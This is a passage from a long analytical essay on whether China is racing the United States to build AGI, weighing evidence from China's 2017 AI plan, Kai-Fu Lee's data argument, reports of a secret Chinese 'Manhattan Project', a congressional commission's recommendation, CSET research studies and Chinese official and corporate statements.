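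The Seoul match is a better candidate for what prompted the plan, since it came sixteen months earlier. The main evidence against it is the programme of May 2016, which came out only two months after the match. The programme's stated purpose was to carry out a guideline that the State Council had issued in 2015, before AlphaGo had played either champion. So the Chinese government was already moving towards a national AI policy and already wanted to catch up with other countries.

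Some of the plan's content also came from Chinese researchers' own ideas. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, argued that the field was entering a new stage. His keywords were big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, systems that combine people and machines, and autonomous systems. The 2017 plan lists nearly the same priorities, some under slightly different names. In November 2017 the government put Pan in charge of the committee that advises it on AI strategy, according to CSET. But his paper also appeared after the match in Seoul, so it isn't evidence that the plan would have looked the same without AlphaGo.

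AlphaGo may well have made the 2017 plan more ambitious. The 2016 programme was mostly about products such as smart homes, cars, drones and wearable devices, and its targets were for 2018. The 2017 plan, issued fourteen months later, runs to 2030, covers basic science and national defence, and aims for an industry worth a trillion yuan. The professors' account is a plausible explanation for the change, but not the only one. The State Council's own explanation was that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy. It didn't mention Go, but a government would be unlikely to admit that a board game had influenced its policy.

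China would probably have adopted a national AI plan even if AlphaGo had not beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul, but the defeat probably brought the plan more money and attention. Records of how officials drafted the plan, or testimony from a named official, could change this conclusion.

The film goes well beyond this. After the historian Orville Schell describes how much China has changed since 1975, the narrator says, "This extraordinary progress goes back to that game of Go." The film itself contains evidence against this claim. The narrator later mentions that Megvii, a facial recognition software company and one of the film's main examples of Chinese success, was founded by three graduates in 2011, before the game.

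### Kai-Fu Lee's argument from data

The film's main argument for why China might win comes from Lee. He says that China has three to four times as many users as the United States, ten times as many food deliveries, 50 times as many mobile payments and 300 times as many shared bicycle rides, which together might produce ten times as much data. He says the amount of data matters more for AI than how brilliant the researchers are. He compares data to oil and tells Frontline that this makes China "the new Saudi Arabia".

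According to Fortune (2018), he also expected in his book that state support and fierce competition between Chinese companies would tip the scale "decisively" in China's favour. He also argued that AI had passed from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. If so, whoever was best at applying known methods would win.

The argument works well for some products. In one scene, the head of a Chinese lending company shows how its software approves a loan in eight seconds using 5,000 features of the applicant, including how low they let their phone battery run. A system like this learns to predict which borrowers will fail to repay from data on past loans, so a company that has made more loans has more data for it to learn from.

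How much extra data helps depends on how quickly its benefit tails off. Suppose a system's error is proportional to *D*^(−0.3), where *D* is the amount of relevant data. Ten times as much data then roughly halves the error, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. That would be a big advantage for a lender, but a rival with a better method might cancel it out.

Whether the data is relevant matters even more. Records of bicycle rides can help predict where people will want bicycles, but they won't teach a system to write software or prove a theorem. Creemers and colleagues made a similar point in 2017, writing that the data behind many applications is tied to a particular language, culture or place. Today's most capable models learn mainly from text. Companies in either country can collect much of it from the public internet, and having many food delivery customers doesn't help them do so.

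Some systems need hardly any data from users. The film shows a 2013 demonstration in which DeepMind's program learns the video game Breakout. Its makers told it only that the goal was to win. After 300 games it played better than a human, and after 500 it had learned to tunnel round the side of the wall. It produced all its data by playing. In October 2017 DeepMind did the same for Go with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any records of human games and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This was already a problem for Kai-Fu Lee's argument from data, and it came from Go, the game that he thought had started the race.

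The idea that the age of discovery was over held up worst. The transformer had appeared in 2017, a year before Lee's book. The most important methods were still very new or yet to come, so brilliant researchers mattered a great deal, and China was well behind in research talent. Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* cites a Chinese report that found China had about 18,200 AI scientists and engineers at the end of 2017, against about 29,000 in the United States. China ranked sixth in the world by its number of the most productive and most cited researchers. The main constraint on Chinese companies today is computing capacity, which depends on the high-end chips that the State Council had listed as a weakness.

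Lee also correctly predicted that the gap between China and the United States would be small compared with the gap between those two and everyone else. Nearly all of the leading AI companies are now American or Chinese. He was more careful in the film than summaries of his book suggest. He said that the United States would deploy self-driving cars first, and put the odds that China would popularise them first at "50-50". Asked who was ahead, he said only that China was "quickly catching up".

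He was not talking about AGI either. He called China the best place for "AI implementation", and he told an audience in San Francisco that AI was nowhere close to displacing humans. Nobody in the film uses the term AGI. The argument is about loans, payments and deliveries, and a viewer who concludes that China's data will make it the first to build AGI has added that claim.

Lee had a financial interest in people believing the argument. His fund had made about 40 investments in AI, and the claim that Chinese AI companies have a decisive advantage implies that they are worth investing in. He had been an early investor in Megvii, which the US government had just blacklisted over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang, and he told the film-makers that he had since reduced his stake. Frontline disclosed all of this, and the narrator says that Lee "makes a great deal of money from AI". But the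 disclosure comes in a part of the film about jobs, long after the argument about data, and no other expert in the film responds to that argument. An interview with a researcher who disagreed would have been more useful to viewers than the disclosure.

### What a documentary can establish

Film is good evidence of what someone said and what a place looks like. *In the Age of AI* shows a car driving itself on a ring road around Beijing and customers paying for fried chicken by showing their faces to a camera. In 2019, these scenes gave viewers reason to doubt that Chinese companies could only copy American ones.

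Comparisons are much harder to film. Megvii's vice-president tells the film-makers that his software recognises a face in less than a tenth of a second, and the software makes a good guess at the director's age. But a demonstration in the company's own office can't show whether an American system was faster or more accurate. Someone would have had to run both on the same set of faces. Claims about causes and the future are harder still to film. Footage of Lee Sedol resigning doesn't show what officials in Beijing thought about it, nor does a scene in a busy start-up show which country will be ahead in ten years.

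Xi did say both sentences in the film, but a viewer would need the rest of the speech to know that one was about infrastructure and the other was an offer to cooperate.

Choosing interviewees is also difficult, because the people who know most about AI companies often own or run them. This was true of Lee, and it is true of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who is interviewed in the feature documentary *The AI Doc* (2026). An interview with Altman is good evidence of what he is willing to say in public, but it can't show whether his company is ahead. The German broadcaster DW called its 2024 documentary *AI supremacy*, but a claim of supremacy, like a claim to lead the world, can be checked only if it specifies a measure.

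Frontline's errors about the plan take up a few sentences of a film mostly about jobs, privacy and surveillance, and they don't undermine its reporting on those subjects. The film-makers name their interviewees, say that Google declined to take part, and report Megvii's objection to the blacklisting. Frontline also publishes its journalistic standards, the film's credits and a full transcript, so anyone can search for the words in Xi's clips, find the speech and check its date in a few minutes. Most of the television reports and online videos that make similar claims publish none of this, so their mistakes are much harder to find.

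## Two reports of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI

Readers can check a film-maker's claims about China's 2017 plan against the published text, but they have no such text for a secret programme. OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, a reference to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended that the United States start a Manhattan Project for AGI, and one of its members said that China was already racing to build AGI.

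### What Altman told intelligence officials

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported Altman's claim in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to Kanchwala's (2026) summary of their article, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Altman told the officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI urgently needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When they pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied it. Intelligence officials investigated and found no evidence that the project existed. One official told the magazine, "It was just being used as a sales pitch."

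Kanchwala names none of these officials and includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI, so the account of the meetings, the search and its result rests on unnamed people whom the two reporters chose to believe. There is some reason to trust their judgment. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times. Farrow also said that Altman's rivals had pushed damaging stories about his private life, and that the reporters had spent months checking these stories and found nothing to support them. But even if they reported the officials' words accurately, a reader can't tell how hard anyone searched in China, or for how long.

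The official was also judging Altman's motives, which an intelligence agency is less well placed to know than whether it found a Chinese project. Kanchwala goes further and writes that Altman reportedly tried to "deceive" the government. Altman may have believed a rumour that was also useful to him. Farrow told WNYC that Altman "often believes what he is saying in the moment". Or he may have heard a garbled account of the State Council's plan of July 2017, though in that case he could have given the officials a translation of the plan.

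Altman had been using the comparison for years, with different opponents. Marantz said in the same interview that Altman emailed Elon Musk in May 2015 to propose a Manhattan Project for AI. On a podcast, StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026), he added that Altman thought it might need up to a billion dollars, and that the "bad guy" in this version was Google. Marantz thinks Altman cast Google as the Nazis when he was talking about business, and China when he was talking about national security. If that's right, the story is better evidence about Altman's audience than about China.

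The evidence is better now than it was in 2017. The original Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb. A Chinese project of that size would have had nine years by now, yet the best Chinese models come from well-known companies and are some months behind the American ones. A secret programme could have failed without anyone abroad hearing of it, but a large and successful one is now very implausible.

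### The commission's evidence

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system the Pentagon uses to make suppliers fill its orders first.

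The chapter opens with a good deal of evidence that China wants to lead in technology:

- The Communist Party has made AI research a priority, both for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles and decision-making.
- China is making "noteworthy investments" in AI, is working to make its own advanced chips, and has taken steps to give its developers more good data.
- The Chinese state has run big technical programmes before, including Project 596, which produced an atomic bomb in 1964.
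- China set market-share targets for ten industries in 2015, and a newspaper calculated that it had met or exceeded 86% of its targets by 2024.

This is decent evidence that China could organise a crash programme if it wanted one, but not that it had begun one. The commission's own summary of the AI competition describes China's results as mixed and puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing capacity and AI models.

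The chapter draws on a hearing in February 2024. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who later told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", co-chaired the panel at which a witness from CSET testified. The witness discussed investment and the institutions behind China's commercial AI industry, which is useful background but a different subject from a secret state project. Helberg also advised the head of Palantir, an American company that sells software to the armed forces.

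The idea of a Manhattan Project may have come from California rather than from anything learned about China. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could run and protect such a programme, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years. It reached a wider audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a manifesto. The commission made its recommendation five months later.

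### Lovely's criticism and the commissioners' defence

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the day the report came out with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He asked why, if there was solid evidence for Helberg's statement, the commission had left it out. Reuters had printed the statement unchallenged, and Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. Lovely objected that the people who said China was racing to build AGI had not shown it, though he did not claim to know that it wasn't.

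He also listed mistakes by the commission, which referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. It also wrote that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text", which is meaningless. These are bad mistakes in a document about national AI policy, and they make it hard to trust the commission's sense of how close AGI is or what building it would take. They matter less for the question of what China was doing, because someone can know Chinese politics well and still muddle the names of OpenAI's products.

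Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans had dozens. A supporter of the commission could reply that American intelligence has also underestimated its rivals. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the CIA was still estimating that the Soviets would most probably have one by 1953.

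Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the recommendation, made a similar argument to Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone thought. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he worried most about Americans being "complacent and asleep at the switch".

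This is an argument for taking precautions, which can be sensible without proof of a threat. But it supports only the claim that China *might* be racing, which is weaker than what Helberg said. An American crash programme could also provoke the Chinese one it was meant to beat. In a paper reported in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors warned that China might respond to an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence with a cyberattack.

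Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, added a long comment, which Lovely reprinted. Part of the comment relays what the physicist Steve Hsu reported after meeting investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. Nobody wanted to risk a billion dollars on one training run without clear approval from the top, and people were confident that China could let the Americans go first and catch up cheaply within a few years. Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West, so his report was surprising coming from him, which I think is why Gwern found it interesting.

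 It is still one traveller's account of his conversations, and anyone working on a secret programme would have kept quiet about it.

Gwern also asked what the United States would do if it built AGI a year or two before China. Chinese leaders, Gwern argued, would see that AGI was possible and start a crash programme of their own. The Americans could then try to sabotage that programme, bomb it, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy a year of fast growth. Gwern doubted that the people calling for a race had chosen any of these options.

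The commission's staff have since described China's aims quite differently. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission, Luong (2026) writes that China has organised its AI policy around open models and rapid use across the economy. She adds that the Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI, and that Chinese documents don't equate it with human intelligence. An honest translator could therefore make a plan for better factory software look like a plan for AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) likewise calls the story of a race between the two countries "misleading".

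### What a large secret programme would leave behind

A data centre that trains an AGI looks much like one that recommends products to shoppers. Both contain the same chips and draw the same kind of power, and they differ only in their software and the orders of whoever runs them. A satellite photograph can therefore show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what it's for. Such photographs settled the argument about Soviet missiles because a missile on a launch pad has only one use.

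Size is still a useful clue, because a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need an enormous number of chips. Luong estimates that training Grok 4, an American model from 2025, took 5 × 10^26 calculations, about 33 times as many as Alibaba's largest model of that year. If an advanced chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, it does about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days, so a secret programme would need around 145,000 chips to match Grok 4 in that time. Each chip might draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city uses.

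Only a few companies make chips of this kind, so investigators can look for the missing ones in sales records, factory output and smuggling cases. New power lines and cooling equipment are visible from above. The programme would be harder to spot if the government spread the work over many existing data centres, but that would take computing capacity away from companies that already have too little. Customers would notice those companies' services slowing down and their new models coming out late.

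Spending is weaker evidence. Luong cites one estimate that China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025, and another that the country's AI investment was $98 billion. The two estimates probably don't count the same things, but the difference between them would cover a programme the size of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion at the time, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money.

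The researchers may be the hardest part of a secret programme to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. If China's best AI researchers left their jobs and went silent, their colleagues abroad would probably notice too. Most Chinese laboratories now publish their models, as Luong notes, though a separate team could be working in secret. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes a database and a trial "watchboard" that analysts could use to follow, and perhaps forecast, such developments. Spying is an older method. According to Fortune (2024), Soviet agents got into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, and stole secrets that sped up the Soviet one.

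Most of these clues would have been much harder to detect in 2017. The largest AI systems then needed far less computing power, so a serious project might have had only a few hundred researchers and some ordinary servers. Officials checking Altman's story would have had to rely mainly on information about hiring and on human sources.

### Whether finding nothing counts as evidence

A lack of evidence for a Chinese programme can be a strong or very weak argument against its existence, depending on how likely a search was to find the programme if it existed.

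Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of a secret programme, and investigators then search and find nothing. If they would have found a real programme four times out of five, the chance drops to about 5%. If they would have found it one time in ten, the chance drops only to about 18%.

The officials who checked Altman's claim had secret sources and were looking for what he described, so their result should count for a fair amount. It would count for more if they had said how they searched. Lovely searched only a report, but his result still has some weight, because the commissioners wanted to persuade Congress and would surely have used good public evidence if they had it. They could not have printed classified evidence, so its absence from the report proves little.

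Finding nothing is also stronger evidence against a large programme than against a small one, and "Manhattan Project" implies a large one. After each failed search, a believer can say the project is smaller and better hidden, but a smaller project would be less reason for a crash programme to beat it.

If finding a secret data centre would make the claim of a crash programme more likely, then looking properly and not finding one must make it at least a little less likely. So the people who treat the lack of evidence as a sign of how well China hides things must be wrong.

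### How the comparison with the atomic bomb holds up

The United States started its atomic bomb programme because it feared a German bomb, and the fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. This evidence was more specific than anything Altman reportedly offered in 2017 or the general evidence of ambition in the commission's chapter.

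It was also badly misleading about the size of the German effort. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work shrank to a modest research project. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which the Americans had done in Chicago in December 1942. An Allied intelligence team learned how little the Germans had achieved when it captured some of their papers in Strasbourg in late 1944.

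The project carried on anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around that time because there was no German bomb to compete with, but hardly anyone followed him. Gwern says the original justification was by then "an outright propaganda lie". That's harsh, since the United States was still at war with Japan, but he is right that the reason for starting the programme no longer applied.

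Someone who agrees with Kuiken can fairly answer that nobody in Washington knew any of this in 1942, and that a mistake in the other direction might have given Hitler the bomb. But the United States was already at war with Germany, and by the end of that year its physicists knew that a chain reaction worked. The target was also clearer, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't. A government trying to acquire AGI would have a much vaguer one, as the commission's confused definition shows.

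The bomb also offers little encouragement about the value of a lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and Stalin made the Soviet programme an urgent priority only after seeing what the American bomb did to Hiroshima.

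## Whether China is trying to build AGI first

The failure to find a secret Chinese AGI programme doesn't show that China isn't trying to build AGI first, because a country could do so openly. Chinese officials, companies and scientists publish a great deal about their aims for AI, but specialists who read the same documents disagree about what they mean. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and colleagues, describes AGI as China's "state-sponsored goal". Two researchers at Washington think tanks, Kyle Chan of Brookings and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think the Chinese government mainly wants AI that helps the economy.

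The answer depends partly on what "China" refers to. The heads of several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI, and some Chinese scientists are trying to build it with public money. There is much weaker evidence that the central government is trying to build it, let alone before the United States does.

### One Chinese term and two English translations

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, combines 通用 ("general" or "for general use") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). Translators write it as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which mean different things in English. The first version of ChatGPT, from 2022, was general-purpose, since the same program could write a letter or explain a contract, but hardly anyone thought it matched people across most cognitive tasks.

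Hannas and Chang think it is beyond dispute that the Chinese term means AGI. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, they said that the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the idea his colleague Ben Goertzel was calling AGI in English. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI, and they say the writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

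Transformer calls 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, "less loaded" than the English one. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, gives a better reason to doubt that China is racing to build AGI, in a debate it staged in early 2025 between an imaginary believer in such a race and an imaginary sceptic. China's leaders first used the term in April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed developing the technology. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained what the term meant. The article was about the difference between AI that does one job and AI that does many, not about machines that outthink people. It said AI that does many jobs was in its "early stages".

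Wang's intention is good evidence of what scientists mean by the term. It is much weaker evidence of what politicians meant by it in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. A translator has to go by the context, which varies a lot:

| Who used the term | What came with it | Likelier meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 | research on agents with the core mental abilities of a person | AGI |
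| Politburo, April 2023 | a call for an "innovation ecosystem", then the article in People's Daily | general-purpose AI |
| Anhui province, around the end of 2023 | a contest for AI applications with over 300 teams | general-purpose AI |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | a promise to "explore development paths" | unclear |

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, makes the fullest case that AGI is Chinese state policy. Johnson counts the Anhui contest and a similar one in Inner Mongolia as steps towards AGI. But no one had built AGI in 2023, when Anhui held its contest. The province offered subsidies to winners who brought their projects there, which looks more like ordinary competition for business.

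The translation even affects whether China's 2017 plan mentions AGI. The plan doesn't use the abbreviation, but Johnson quotes a line of the Chinese text that lists mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能 among the subjects for research. If one accepts Hannas and Chang's translation, it is too strong to say that the plan doesn't mention AGI at all. Yet Johnson says later in the same article that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. In CSET's 2023 study *China's Cognitive AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and two colleagues write that the plan names general AI as "a key to dominating world AI", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one research topic. On the same page, they translate 通用人工智能 as "General Purpose AI".

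### What Chinese companies say they want

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said, "Our destination is AGI." In early 2025 DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, provided all of its funding, so Liang had no outside investors to impress. But a grand aim may help him recruit.

Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, called AGI his company's "ultimate goal" in early 2025 and described it as AI that could do more than 80% of what people can. He reasoned that because wages make up half of the world's economic output, AGI would create the largest industry. By September 2025, Johnson reports, Wu was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba rents out computing capacity and had just promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on it over three years, so Wu had good reason to tell shareholders that demand would be enormous.

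In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan says that China's AI industry talks less about AGI than American companies do, and names Liang and Wu as exceptions. ChinaTalk adds the heads of three more companies. Tang Jie of Zhipu wants to "plan for AGI based on large models", Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March. These five companies make many of China's best-known models, so the exceptions are a significant part of the industry. Robin Li of Baidu is more doubtful, and has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

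These statements may not mean much. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said in March 2026 that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money and attract attention. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, which reproduces his remarks, adds that Chinese companies often lack a shared definition of AGI even internally. Zhu is promoting a rival approach, but he is probably right about some of these entrepreneurs.

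Wanting to build AGI is also different from wanting to build it before the Americans. Tang came closest to describing a race when he spoke of aiming "to lead the world". Liang and Wu were describing their companies' goals, and Wu's reason was commercial.

### The CSET studies of Chinese research

Hannas and Chang also looked for evidence of Chinese aims in what Chinese scientists publish. For the 2023 study, they and their colleagues listed twelve subjects they thought might lead to AGI, such as memory, reasoning, computer vision, artificial emotion and chips modelled on the brain. They searched for these subjects in Chinese and English, mainly among papers from 2018 to 2022, and an expert helped them discard results that seemed irrelevant. They then searched by name for leading Chinese scientists and the people who wrote the most promising papers.

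This left 850 papers with more than 2,000 authors. The team concluded that Chinese claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. CSET goes further in a one-page summary of the study, saying China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy".

The study is good evidence that many capable Chinese scientists work on these twelve subjects. But a researcher who improves how well a camera recognises objects may have no interest in AGI. The team put 61 of the 850 papers, about 7%, in a separate group for work about AGI in general. Some of the other authors no doubt had AGI in mind too, but the totals don't show how many.

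The study also doesn't compare China with any other country. The same search for papers by Canadian or French scientists would probably find hundreds too, but few people would conclude that either country was racing to build AGI.

The study also cannot show how much of Chinese AI research is about AGI, because the team excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, surveillance and other applications. Nor are those excluded papers, on their own, evidence that China cares only about applications. When choosing whose work to search for next, the team favoured papers with state funding, among other factors. The sample therefore leans towards state-funded work and is a poor guide to how strongly the state supports AGI.

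The study's team reports that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70% of the total. That figure is probably too high, because it is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals and so seems to count a paper twice if it has authors from two of them.

The authors acknowledge the larger weaknesses. They let others inspect the 850 papers, but say that outsiders can't reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection. They also say that the route to AGI they studied, modelling human thought, may not be the quickest. The study did not focus on large language models, so it barely covers the kind of work that made DeepSeek famous. The authors have a professional interest in the subject being important, though they also know it far better than most people who write about it. They recommend a national programme to do more research of this kind, and Hannas used to be the CIA's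 senior expert on Chinese open sources.

### Chinese scientists who doubt language models

In the United States, people who talk about a race to AGI usually mean a race to build larger language models. Several leading Chinese scientists think building larger models won't produce AGI, at least not by itself. Hannas and colleagues collected their views in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. Tang, who builds language models, thinks human-level AI will have to be "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun of Peking University expects larger models to keep improving but thinks AGI also needs live information from several senses and ideas from the brain. Zhu compares the progress of China's language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

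Zhu also complained that these models can't reason mathematically. That complaint is out of date, since AI systems have now solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, such as the one on Navier–Stokes. His other doubts may also become outdated, but they affect what he works on.

Researchers at Zhu's institute, which Beijing's city government and the national science ministry support, have built a simulated child called Tong Tong. She started in a small room with toys and now does household chores and investigates small mysteries in a virtual town. Zhu calls her the first AGI agent, so by his account China is already the first country to build AGI. Hardly anyone agrees, and it would be odd to call Tong Tong a rival to GPT-6 Astra. But the institute is using public money to try to build AGI, so it is wrong to say flatly that the Chinese state has no interest in AGI.

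Zhu isn't the only one with state support. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's leading state-funded institutes are exploring ways to AGI that give AI a body. In CSET's *Peer Watch* (December 2025), Hannas, Chang and two colleagues describe AI in robots and drones as both a business and a path to AGI. Chan sees the same push into robots and cars, but describes it as an alternative to the American race for AGI. A company that sells humanoid robots to warehouses could be pursuing both business and AGI, though most such companies would probably be satisfied with the business.

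### What the government has written

China's main AI policy statement is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025. It is a programme to get AI into science, industry, consumer products and public services, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Transformer reports that the initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

Johnson argues that the State Council's document makes "applied AGI" a national goal because it calls for AI agents and large models throughout the economy. But none of the Chinese phrases he quotes from the document contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. He also cites a June 2025 meeting at which industry officials discussed 通用大模型, or "general large models", and concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. A general large model is what English speakers call a foundation model, the kind of system behind any modern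 chatbot, so the discussion does not show that China is pursuing AGI.

He has stronger evidence than this. In 2022 Zhu's institute became the host of a national key laboratory for general AI. In 2023 Beijing's city government called for exploring new paths to AGI through robots and brain-inspired systems. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That is competitive language, but Xi was talking about AI as a whole, and Johnson notes that Xi gave equal weight to putting it to use.

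The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does use the term AGI. Transformer takes the plan's promise to "explore development paths" as a sign that the government hasn't committed to one approach. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had said in nearly the same words that China must explore the development of general AI in multiple ways. Hannas and colleagues cite his statement as evidence that China is deliberately trying several routes at once. Both readings fit a government that wants to keep its options open, and neither suggests that it is in a great hurry.

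Sheehan told Transformer that the AI+ Initiative closely matches how Chinese leaders thought about AI six years earlier. The leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals over the next five years, which he sees as the opposite of betting everything on one breakthrough.

### What the government has done

The most telling decision came after the United States relaxed its export controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to Chan, the Chinese government restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. A government desperate to reach AGI before the Americans would surely have taken every chip it could get. China may be preparing for a longer race in which it can't depend on an American supplier, but that would still mean accepting slower progress now.

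The government has also not concentrated its computing capacity in one place. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them across many small data centres that were often partly idle. The industry ministry named 通用人工智能 as a priority in one round of funding, but the projects involved data centres of 1,024 chips, and the other priorities included the metaverse. In 2023, regulators made Baidu wait months to release its chatbot to the public.

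ChinaTalk's believer cites the Bank of China's announcement in January 2025 that it would put a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) into AI over five years. But the money is for robots, new materials and drones as well as models and chips.

Transformer calls centralised computing a necessary condition for a serious state effort to build AGI. This is reasonable, but the American government hasn't centralised computing either. That doesn't mean the United States has no interest in AGI, since American companies have built their own huge clusters. China's scattered chips show that the state isn't running a crash programme, but Chinese leaders would probably still be delighted if Alibaba built AGI, provided that they could control it.

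### Whether the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion.

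He calls it plausible that AI will reach a point where a lead becomes lasting, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). But he disputes the claim that China is acting on this theory. He also fears that Americans who believe the claim will race and that China will respond, making the claim true.

The American and Chinese governments talk about AI in clearly different ways. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Ding Xuexiang, the Chinese vice premier in charge of science policy, has said that China won't take part in "unrestrained international competition" in AI. Graham Webster of Stanford University told Transformer that Americans describe AGI as a heroic feat that begins a new era, and that he doesn't see this in most Chinese discussion.

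But Chinese officials have a good reason not to talk about a race in public, since it would strengthen the American case for export controls. Some Chinese race talk exists anyway. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was passing from weak to strong AI, which usually means something close to AGI, and that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion holds up well for the story about superintelligence and lasting dominance, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders see no competition with the United States over AI.

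The sceptics are also less independent of each other than they look. Transformer's article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom had already written *Against racing to AGI*, rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh and ChinaTalk. On the other side, all the CSET studies described here have Hannas and Chang as lead authors. Transformer discloses that its main funder has also paid for work at CSET, so the funding doesn't explain why the two disagree.

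### Statements from the second half of 2026

In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on global governance of AI. Early in the speech, he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). China's economic planning agency had made the same comparison in People's Daily. The comparison suits a government that wants AI in every part of the economy, although Britain did gain a lot from having steam engines first. Xi also asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" So he has more in mind than better factory software, though we can't tell from the question who he expects to build such machines.

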